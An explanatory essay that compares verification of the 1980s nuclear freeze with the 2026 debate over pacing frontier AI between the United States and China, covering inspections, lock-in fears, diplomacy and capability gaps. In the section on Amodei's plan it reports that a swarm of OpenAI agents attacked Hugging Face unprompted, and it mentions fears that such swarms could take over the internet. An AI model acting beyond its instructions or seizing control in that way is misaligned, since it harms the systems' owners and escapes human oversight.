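Warhead assembly was the hardest part of the freeze to verify, because it can be done in fairly small buildings and gives off little that a satellite can detect. The Texas Observer quoted a warning that a secret stockpile could be "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through". The model freeze would have closed the known plants, such as Pantex in Texas and its Soviet counterparts. By the proposal's estimate, secret replacements would have taken at least two or three years to build, and in that time negotiators would have put all nuclear facilities under safeguards. The administration answered that even very intrusive inspections would give little confidence that a ban on making warheads was being obeyed. Its officials were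 probably right that inspectors could not rule out a small hidden workshop, although inspectors could have confirmed that the large plants had shut.

### Factories and deployed weapons

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in July 1981 that it had identified 134 major final assembly plants for Soviet weapons of all kinds and more than 3,500 installations that supplied them. Forty-nine plants made missile equipment. This was good evidence that the United States could tell if the main missile plants had closed. But thousands of suppliers would have stayed open, many of which also made parts for tanks, aircraft or space rockets. The model freeze would have shut only the final assembly plants at first and let the factories that made missile parts keep operating.

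Warnke wanted American inspectors to visit the assembly plants at least once to confirm that the Soviet Union had dismantled the equipment. Satellites could then monitor the plants for signs of reopening. Lowenthal and Freedman worried about missiles that were kept at the factory or assembled near launch sites. The SS-17 and SS-18 made this concern more serious because compressed gas pushes them out of the silo before their engines fire, so crews can reuse the silo if they have a spare missile. How quickly they could reload was in dispute.

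Deployed missiles, even mobile ones, were much easier to count. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said counting mobile missiles was harder than counting silos but "a manageable task", because a force large enough to matter needs support bases and training exercises. The Reagan administration itself regularly published the exact number of SS-20 launchers and accused Moscow of breaking its own European moratorium by finishing bases begun earlier, which undermined the claim that deployment could not be monitored.

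Satellites, however, could not show whether a missile in its silo had one warhead or a dozen, or whether technicians had improved its guidance software, as the Heritage Foundation pointed out. SALT II dealt with the warheads through a counting rule based on past tests. The rule set a legal limit of ten warheads for the SS-18, although the missile could carry many more. A ban on flight tests would have discouraged crews from adding warheads, because they could not have tested the new arrangement.

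### Weapons with two uses

Aircraft and cruise missiles that carry either nuclear or conventional weapons were the hardest to monitor. Their factories would stay open, because a freeze left conventional forces alone. The SALT II negotiators had distinguished large bombers by visible structural differences related to an aircraft's task. The Soviet Union used Bear and Bison aircraft for reconnaissance and naval missions as well as in the bomber force, so the two sides needed complex rules to decide which ones counted as bombers. In a fighter-bomber, the equipment for dropping a nuclear bomb may be a few components in the cockpit and the wing.

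The federation's model would have frozen the number of each type of these aircraft but allowed both sides to build new ones to replace the old. It relied on a retired intelligence official's view that nuclear units stand out because of their special training, communications and guards. Sea-launched cruise missiles needed still more rules. A navy could have put nuclear versions only on ships that already had a nuclear role, and would have had to retire equivalent weapons elsewhere. Such rules were much more complicated than the simple halt the movement had promised. Several Soviet arms control experts conceded that dual-use weapons raised complicated questions, though they thought leaders with the political will could settle them.

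### Why a total ban might be easier to check

Forsberg answered many of these difficulties by pointing out that a freeze would ban everything. Monitors enforcing a quota of 50 missiles a year have to count accurately enough to notice the fifty-first, whereas under a ban any new missile is a violation and there is no count to dispute. Herbert Scoville, the president of the Arms Control Association, also thought a freeze that "stops everything" was much easier to verify than a ceiling that allowed some programmes to continue.

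The parts of a total ban also reinforce one another. To add a new missile force, a government has to produce nuclear material, assemble warheads, build missiles, test them and send them to trained units. Suppose that monitors have only a 20 per cent chance of noticing each of these five steps, and that the chances are independent. The probability that they notice at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

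A two-in-three chance of detection would be good given such weak evidence, but a cheater can skip steps. If he makes warheads from old material and puts them on existing missiles, only assembly and deployment remain to be detected, and the probability of detection falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. The chances of detecting each step may also not be independent, since a government good enough at secrecy to hide one step will probably hide the others well.

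The argument for a total ban is therefore strong for missile flights and for whole new weapons. It fails for warhead assembly because a cheater could assemble warheads without doing anything else that monitors would detect, and for dual-use weapons because the factories would stay open. Exceptions for maintenance weaken it further. Warnke supported a freeze but would not say without reservation that a more comprehensive treaty is easier to verify, because nobody had established procedures for checking production. Another speaker at the same hearing noted that more small violations would be detected under a comprehensive agreement, but that Washington would then have to decide which of them justified ending it.

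Von Hippel suggested starting with the parts that earlier negotiators had studied: SALT II, a complete test ban and a halt to producing weapons material. Garwin thought governments with the political will could finish such a package in a couple of months. He wanted about two years of studies for anything broader, preferably conducted jointly with Soviet experts. The smaller package would have left production of new missiles for later, and SALT II would have permitted much of it.

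### How many secret warheads would matter?

President Nixon told his SALT negotiators in 1969 that an agreement must allow "adequate" verification. In practice this meant the United States should be able to detect any violation large enough to affect its security, in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded stricter verification because it suspected Moscow of violating SALT II, which Carter's officials had called adequately verifiable.

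Supporters answered that each side had about 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so a few hidden ones would make no difference. A secret plant making 100 warheads a year for five years would add 500, or between 1.7 and 2.5 per cent of the total. Their military effect matters more than their number. In the calculation for a Soviet attack on 1,000 Minuteman silos with a CEP of 280 metres, a silo had a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving two warheads. If Soviet planners aimed the 500 secret warheads at 250 of those silos, two more at each, each one's chance of surviving would fall to about 5 per cent. The attack would destroy about 44 more silos, with some 92 American warheads in them. The United States would still have around 3,600 warheads, including those at sea and on bombers.

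The Soviet Union would also need missiles to carry the 500 warheads. That would take 50 extra SS-18s with ten warheads each, and missiles are far harder to hide than warheads. By the SALT standard, this violation would have been tolerable even if nobody had found it for five years. Forsberg wanted cuts after a freeze, and secret warheads would matter more as both sides made them. If each side had 5,000 warheads, 500 secret ones would equal a tenth of that force.

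The two standards also treat the odds of detection differently. American officials described anything below a 50 per cent chance of detection as "low confidence". Harold Brown thought a Soviet planner would probably regard even a chance somewhat below 50 per cent as "a prohibitively high risk", because discovery could bring back the arms race and end any hope of further agreements. This assumes that Moscow wanted the freeze to last, since a government already planning to leave it would have had less to fear from discovery.

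William Colby, who had directed the CIA under Nixon and Ford, disagreed with the administration. In June 1982 he called a freeze "adequately verifiable", according to The Baltimore Sun's *Ex-CIA chief favors nuclear arms freeze* (1982). He thought any nuclear accord would make monitoring easier because it would give Washington the right to demand explanations. Reagan's own START proposals had not met the stricter standard either. They were less demanding than a freeze, but his officials had still not agreed on how to verify them when the talks broke off.

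### What Moscow would accept

For most of the nuclear age the Soviet government refused to let foreign inspectors see its weapons. In the 1960s the United States insisted on inspections for strategic weapons, and the talks moved slowly. SALT I became possible in 1972 only after Washington dropped the demand and relied on satellites.

Moscow had begun to relax this refusal by 1982. It had accepted inspections in the test ban talks and volunteered part of its civilian nuclear programme for IAEA inspection. *The Texas Observer* reported that the first secretary of the Soviet embassy in Washington had indicated that his government would accept on-site inspection under a comprehensive agreement. The formal Soviet proposal of 1983 was more cautious. It relied on national technical means and the joint commission set up under SALT to discuss complaints, with "additional cooperative measures" if necessary.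 American negotiators could have explored that phrase, but the text did not commit Moscow to opening any warhead plants to inspectors.

In 1986, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, American scientists set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so for the first seven months the scientists had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They could still measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was the information missing from the formula for estimating a test's yield. The experiment showed that Moscow would admit foreign instruments close to a secret site, but not that the instruments would have detected a small hidden test.

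The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further. Inspectors visited declared bases, watched the other side destroy its missiles, and could inspect at short notice. Each country also kept resident monitors outside one of the other's missile plants. Colby told senators that the arrangements were a "remarkable breakthrough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Chief Hails INF Pact Verification* (1988). Critics of the treaty still saw opportunities for cheating. The inspections continued until 2001.

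This experience partly supports Forsberg. Because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, a single one found after the deadline was a violation. Verification was harder where a permitted missile resembled a banned one. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so American monitors had to check that the plant was not shipping SS-20s as SS-25s. The inspections also missed dozens of SS-23s, a banned type, which Moscow had given to three of its allies before signing and had not declared. These came to light in 1990.

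The treaty did not test the weakest part of a freeze, because it let each side remove the warheads from its missiles and keep the nuclear material. It also met Dobrynin's old condition that inspection come only with disarmament, whereas a freeze in 1982 would have required Moscow to accept inspections at once, with cuts left for later.

### Unequal openness

If both countries had agreed to stop at the same level, the United States would have kept to it, because a secret weapons programme would need money from Congress and would employ thousands of people, any of whom might talk to a newspaper. Shearer thought such a programme had practically no chance of approval. The Soviet government faced neither obstacle, so it could have hidden weapons above the agreed level and added to them every year while American plants stood idle. The difficulty of verification therefore supports the lock-in charge,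 because a freeze on equal terms could put one side at a disadvantage even if the two forces were equal at the start.

Detecting a violation would not necessarily have restored the balance. An American president would have needed evidence he could publish that would also convince the Senate, perhaps without revealing how a satellite or an agent had obtained it. Jeffrey Barlow of the Heritage Foundation argued that governments that want an agreement to survive tend to persuade themselves that the other side is complying.

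Inspections would have reduced the inequality in information, since Moscow could already learn a great deal from congressional hearings and American trade journals. Washington stood to learn more from each inspection, which gave the Soviet government a reason to resist them. Shearer suggested that the United States begin by admitting Soviet inspectors without asking for the same in return, so that the Soviets would get used to the practice. A CIA official who circulated Shearer's study in August 1985 was unconvinced, and asked why anyone would want limits sweeping enough to need on-site inspection with a country so "neurotic about secrecy and deception".

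Soviet secrecy would have continued without a freeze, and the United States would have had fewer ways to get around it. In 1986, when Reagan was preparing to abandon SALT II, Colby warned that the United States would lose information Moscow had provided under the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA to Suffer if SALT Is Dumped*. The Soviet Union could also have openly built weapons that it would have had to hide under a freeze.

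The most serious error may have been in the estimate of how many warheads the Soviets already had. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 warheads in 1986, 50 percent more than the highest estimate used in the freeze debate. If the estimates were already too low in 1982, a freeze would have preserved a Soviet lead in total warheads that American officials did not know about. The lead's military value would have depended on how many of those warheads had a missile or an aircraft to carry them, and American satellites could count missiles and aircraft.

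## Who says a freeze on frontier AI would lock in a disadvantage

In 2026 the charge that a freeze locks in disadvantage returned in the debate over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American officials said China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. Chinese state media said the slowdown Americans were proposing would keep China behind. The two sides were often talking about different proposals.

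### What each proposal would stop

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity, through international coordination, to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability, either in one country or, as the letter asked, internationally. A government could turn that power into a freeze by postponing the date indefinitely, but the letter asked only for the ability to slow the research.

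Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, set out a fuller plan in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

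His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This part of his plan is closest to a freeze because it would rule out one route to progress, but companies could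 still improve their models by other routes.

Other people do want a halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban resembles a freeze on new types of weapon, because weaker systems could continue to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to sign a treaty against superintelligence. By September 2026 Soares was making his case on Tucker Carlson's show, which startled the hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

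The lock-in charge depends mostly on who would have to slow down. The 2023 letter and the treaty would bind Chinese labs as well as American ones. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the second step of Amodei's plan would bind only labs in democratic countries, and he accepts that their lead over China limits how much they can slow down.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". If he is right, two governments that agreed to slow to a set pace would struggle to tell whether either was keeping to it.

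### "We can't pause"

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the best-known statement of the American objection on 8 September, a few days before Amodei's essay. He told a Breitbart News event in Washington: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also reports his warning that American defences would not matter if China pulled away. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, interpreted his remarks as aimed at Americans who did not want large data centres near their homes.

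So Bessent was arguing against stopping alone. If China also stopped, and the United States could confirm it, his objection as he put it would no longer apply. Vice-President JD Vance had made a similar argument in May 2025. If America paused out of concern for safety, he said, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", a remark quoted in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race*. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

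President Trump rejected Amodei's call on different grounds, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports. On 26 September, the day after the White House announced talks with China on AI, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Strictly, Trump cannot claim that a freeze would lock in a disadvantage, because he says the United States is ahead. A freeze that both countries observed would preserve the American lead. He would give up the chance to turn that lead into a victory, but this matters only if the race has an end that one side can reach first. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy each advance, as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly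 after four years.

In an interview with Axios in early October, Bessent said the United States could not let China overtake it. When asked about AI executives who wanted regulation, he said they should slow down on their own, according to an Arabic report of the interview in El Balad. That advice is hard to reconcile with his September warning, though he may not have expected the executives to follow it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had done so, the United States would have lost about as much ground as under a law that slowed those two companies.

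Much American distrust concerns whether Beijing wants an agreement at all. *The Economist*'s *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (May 2026) gives the fullest account. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the magazine that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". In 2024 the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts to talks in Geneva. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. American diplomats also recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

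The closest thing to evidence of cheating is an allegation of copying. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models. The agencies said the companies might have done so "with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times. The allegations are a good reason to insist on checks, but they do not show that China would break an agreement to slow down, since it has never signed one.

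The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race cannot slow down, and bases its case on verification. It cites Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, under which well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and each would need to verify that the others "have actually stopped".

### China's fear of second place

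The objection that exactly matches the lock-in charge comes from the Chinese side. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told *The Economist* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The magazine's article, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. It says this history has made officials wary of deals that may slow China's development or "lock them into a second-tier status", but does not expressly attribute that phrase to Zhao. Because this is an outside description of how Chinese officials think, it needs checking against what they and the state press say in public.

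Chinese state media attacked Amodei's plan in much the same terms. *China Daily* wrote that one of its aims was "to blunt China's AI advance", and compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Tom's Hardware quotes both remarks in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The *Global Times* accused the plan's backers of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

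These newspapers have a political purpose, but they could draw on Amodei's own statements. He argued that pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His company, Anthropic, argues in a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028 that democracies "must lead" in AI. If American labs slow down voluntarily while Washington restricts the chips Chinese labs can buy, keeping China second is one of the plan's purposes.

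Trump has described a similar arrangement for chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he suggested in November that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

Chinese scholars outside the government expect American pressure to continue whoever is president. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, said that three successive American administrations had treated China as their most important strategic competitor in AI. NDTV Profit reported that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gives another reason for Chinese reluctance in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident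 channel*. He says that the United States has an advantage, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would lose its chance to catch up if both sides stopped.

Yet Chinese officials have also spoken in favour of slowing down. At an event in the US Capitol in April, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development. Chinese diplomats have suggested a pause. Fedasiuk would call this theatre, and a country that is behind can safely propose a pause if it expects the leading country to refuse.

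The demand at Geneva suggests another explanation. China may be willing to discuss restraint if the United States lifts its export controls, because a slowdown would then leave China free to close the gap in hardware. China's plan for global AI governance also asks the West to share its technology with poorer countries. Amodei wants the chip controls to stay in place during any talks, so he and China could both favour slowing down in principle and still find no terms they both accept.

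### The replies from supporters of pacing

The AI Futures Project answers the American objection by arguing that slowing American labs would also slow China, since the American models within reach of Chinese companies would be less capable. The agencies' accusation gives this argument some support. If Chinese developers improve their systems partly by training them on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, a slowdown in the United States would leave them with weaker models to learn from.

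The argument applies only to progress that comes from copying. A Chinese lab doing original research would continue at its own speed, and the closer it was to the frontier, the less it would need American models. An American slowdown could therefore become risky if it lasted more than a short time. Asia Society puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

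The economist Kenneth Rogoff draws a different conclusion from Chinese copying. In a column on interest.co.nz, he argues that if China can imitate or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race is "a recipe for disaster", because the United States would be creating ever more powerful systems for both countries. He concludes that lasting safety will need some international cooperation. This is a strong reply to Trump, who wants to stay ahead by going faster, but a weaker one to Bessent, who could agree that cooperation is needed and still doubt that China would take part.

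Other critics question the premise that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also count. If Bauschard is right, the United States could tolerate falling a little behind for a while in exchange for a mutual slowdown, and China would have the same reason to accept second place.

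Supporters also want to find out what China would accept. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its bilateral dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. It says the aim is to keep cooperation possible. Neither country has to slow down during the talks, so the United States would lose little by asking. If Beijing refused even to discuss verification, American officials would have better evidence for Bessent's view.

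*The Economist* describes three kinds of cooperation that could serve as successive tests:

- The two governments explain their plans and concerns to each other.
- They agree on how to test models for dangerous behaviour, but keep the results to themselves.
- They share the results and accept checks, perhaps inspections or reports on data-centre activity to an international umpire.

Even the first might help. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, thinks that governments reading the same technical papers "may both take reasonable actions in response". Each side has a reason to withhold its results at the second, because data about a model's safety is hard to separate from data that helps build a better one, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out. Some people in China already suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain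 the country's technology. China's consent to the third would be the most informative, because such checks are intrusive and Beijing could not grant them merely for show.

How Americans describe China may affect whether it will negotiate. In a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose. That would make talks easier to begin but would not settle the dispute over chips.

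### The US–China dialogue since September

The two governments had few earlier commitments on AI to build on. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, would control nuclear weapons. In October 2025 Trump and Xi promised to "work together" on AI. In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

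According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Trump and Xi agreed at the Washington summit a few days later to what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

An incident channel avoids the lock-in problem because neither country has to give up any capability. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set one up, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be likely to trigger a warning. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most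 that relations between the two countries would allow.

Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York in the second week of November. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

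Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. The new rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the need for at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what they would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. Neither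 leader is reported to have proposed slowing AI development.

The most definite result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This extends the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other military decisions, but it restricts only how armed forces use AI, so companies can still build more capable systems. Press reports from Shenzhen describe no separate session of the new dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

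## How far the nuclear case applies to AI

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI without agreeing on which country a freeze would favour. In the nuclear debate, the answer depended on how each side counted its weapons, the date of the freeze and how much a lead was worth. AI raises the same questions and a new one, because Chinese companies build partly on what American companies have already made.

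### Who is ahead, and by how much

Most estimates give the American lead in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated a single Chinese model. NDTV reports on a British government study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described how far new American curbs on chips and copying might widen the gap. Two other estimates are percentages, one from Bloomberg Intelligence in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) and one from Stanford University, cited in Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

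| Source | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Each country's best public models, by release date |
| CAISI, April 2026 | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier |
| British study, in NDTV | 4 to 7 months | Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | up to 9 months | Open-weight models with the frontier, after the new curbs |
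| Stanford, in Hajdari, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent | Ratings of the top model from each country |
| Bloomberg, in The Business Times, October 2026 | 3 per cent | Scores on one benchmark |

Most estimates of China's lag in months measure how long ago the best American models were as capable as China's best model is now. If the United States alone stopped, it would be more useful to know how long China would need to reach today's American frontier. That is a forecast, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and it depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

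The percentages make the lead look much smaller than it is. Stanford's 2.7 per cent is a difference of 39 points. If the scores are chess-style ratings, as their size suggests, the American model would win about 56 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The percentage itself would then mean little, because such ratings have no natural zero. In Bloomberg's comparison, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Less than eight weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American model scored 65, though a newer American model and a change in that index's method account for part of the wider gap.

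The American advantage in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk puts it at about 16 to 1 between the leading labs, even counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan added that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale. Heim argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that total computing power matters more than a snapshot of the best models. He also expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but on Epoch's index they did not.

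China leads on other measures. Chan reported that developers had downloaded Chinese models from the platform Hugging Face more often than American ones, and that one Chinese company had made over 5,000 humanoid robots in a year. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* argues that users who want to run a strong model on their own machines, without the developer's permission, may find that only a Chinese model is suitable.

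In 1982 each superpower had strategic weapons that could offset the other's. China's lead in downloads does little to offset its sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power in the race to build the next frontier model. The balance therefore looks more like that of 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, and China has the stronger case that a freeze would lock in a disadvantage. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that Bessent said earlier in 2026 that a protocol on AI safety was possible only because the United States was ahead.

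### Two weeks in the summer of 2025

Missile generations lasted about fifteen years, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. A few weeks can therefore matter as much to a freeze as years did in the 1980s. The table lists each country's best released model on four dates in 2025, with its score on Epoch's index.

| Freeze at the end of | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
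|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Grok 4, 147.4 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 141.8 | 5.7 |
| 25 July | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3 Thinking, 145.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 August | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3 Thinking, 145.3 | 4.7 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |

Alibaba's release on 25 July cut the American lead over China by more than half in a day, and OpenAI restored most of it within two weeks. A freeze on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, would have preserved an 8-point lead, four times the lead on 25 July. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. The scores have wide margins of error. Epoch puts Qwen3 between 142 and 148 and Grok 4 between 145 and 149, so negotiators on 25 July could not have been sure that there was a gap at all.

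A missile programme gave years of warning, but a government cannot easily predict when a foreign company will release its next model. Companies would also have a reason to rush models out during the talks, much as the 1972 rule on unfinished silos rewarded a side for starting construction.

The choice of what to freeze matters for AI too. If the two governments banned new training but allowed releases, labs with finished but unreleased models would gain, and most of those labs are American. If they banned releases, the same labs would visibly lose the most, though they could still use the models themselves.

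Chips and factories take longer to build, so their timing problem looks more like the nuclear one. According to Chan, Chinese chipmakers aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 in one to two years. A freeze on new chips now would stop that expansion, and China could complain that it was stuck at one-sixteenth of American computing power. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

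Suppose the American stock is 1,600 units and the Chinese stock is 100. If the United States added 800 in a year and China added a fiftieth of that, the ratio would rise from 16 to 1 to about 21 to 1. A chip freeze would favour China compared with these planned additions, as long as China could not buy or rent American chips. But China does both on a large scale, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. A production freeze that kept export controls would therefore affect the two countries differently from one that left trade open.

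### Whether a lead ever stops mattering

The overkill argument held that extra warheads add nothing once each side can destroy the other. It relied on the fact that neither side could protect its cities or find the other's submarines. Neither condition has an obvious counterpart in a contest between AI systems. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that mutually assured destruction does not apply to AI hacking. If China's models could break into American banks, the United States could hardly answer with nuclear weapons, and it could not hack back if better Chinese models were also defending Chinese networks.

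Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, also conclude that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. They cite an Anthropic model that in April 2026 found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A self-improving AI would strengthen their case, because a small lead could then grow by itself.

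A lead in AI might also stop mattering. Software has a limited number of flaws, and Noahpinion allows that AI might find and patch them all before an attacker could use them. After that, a better model would help an attacker little. Many users also already have models good enough for ordinary work. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on a Chinese model because it is fast, capable and cheap. And a country that kept its submarines safe could still retaliate against an attack on its survival, whatever models the attacker had.

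A certain level of AI capability may be enough for a fixed task such as answering customers, but not for a contest in which the other side's defences also improve. How long a lead lasts matters too. In the autumn the Chinese company Z.ai claimed a score of 84.5 per cent on one test of finding software flaws, slightly above that of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had verified the result, and Mythos was still ahead on other measures. But if rivals usually catch up within about half a year, a government that wanted to exploit a lead would have to act quickly, before the other side used equally good models to patch its systems.

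### What inspectors could count

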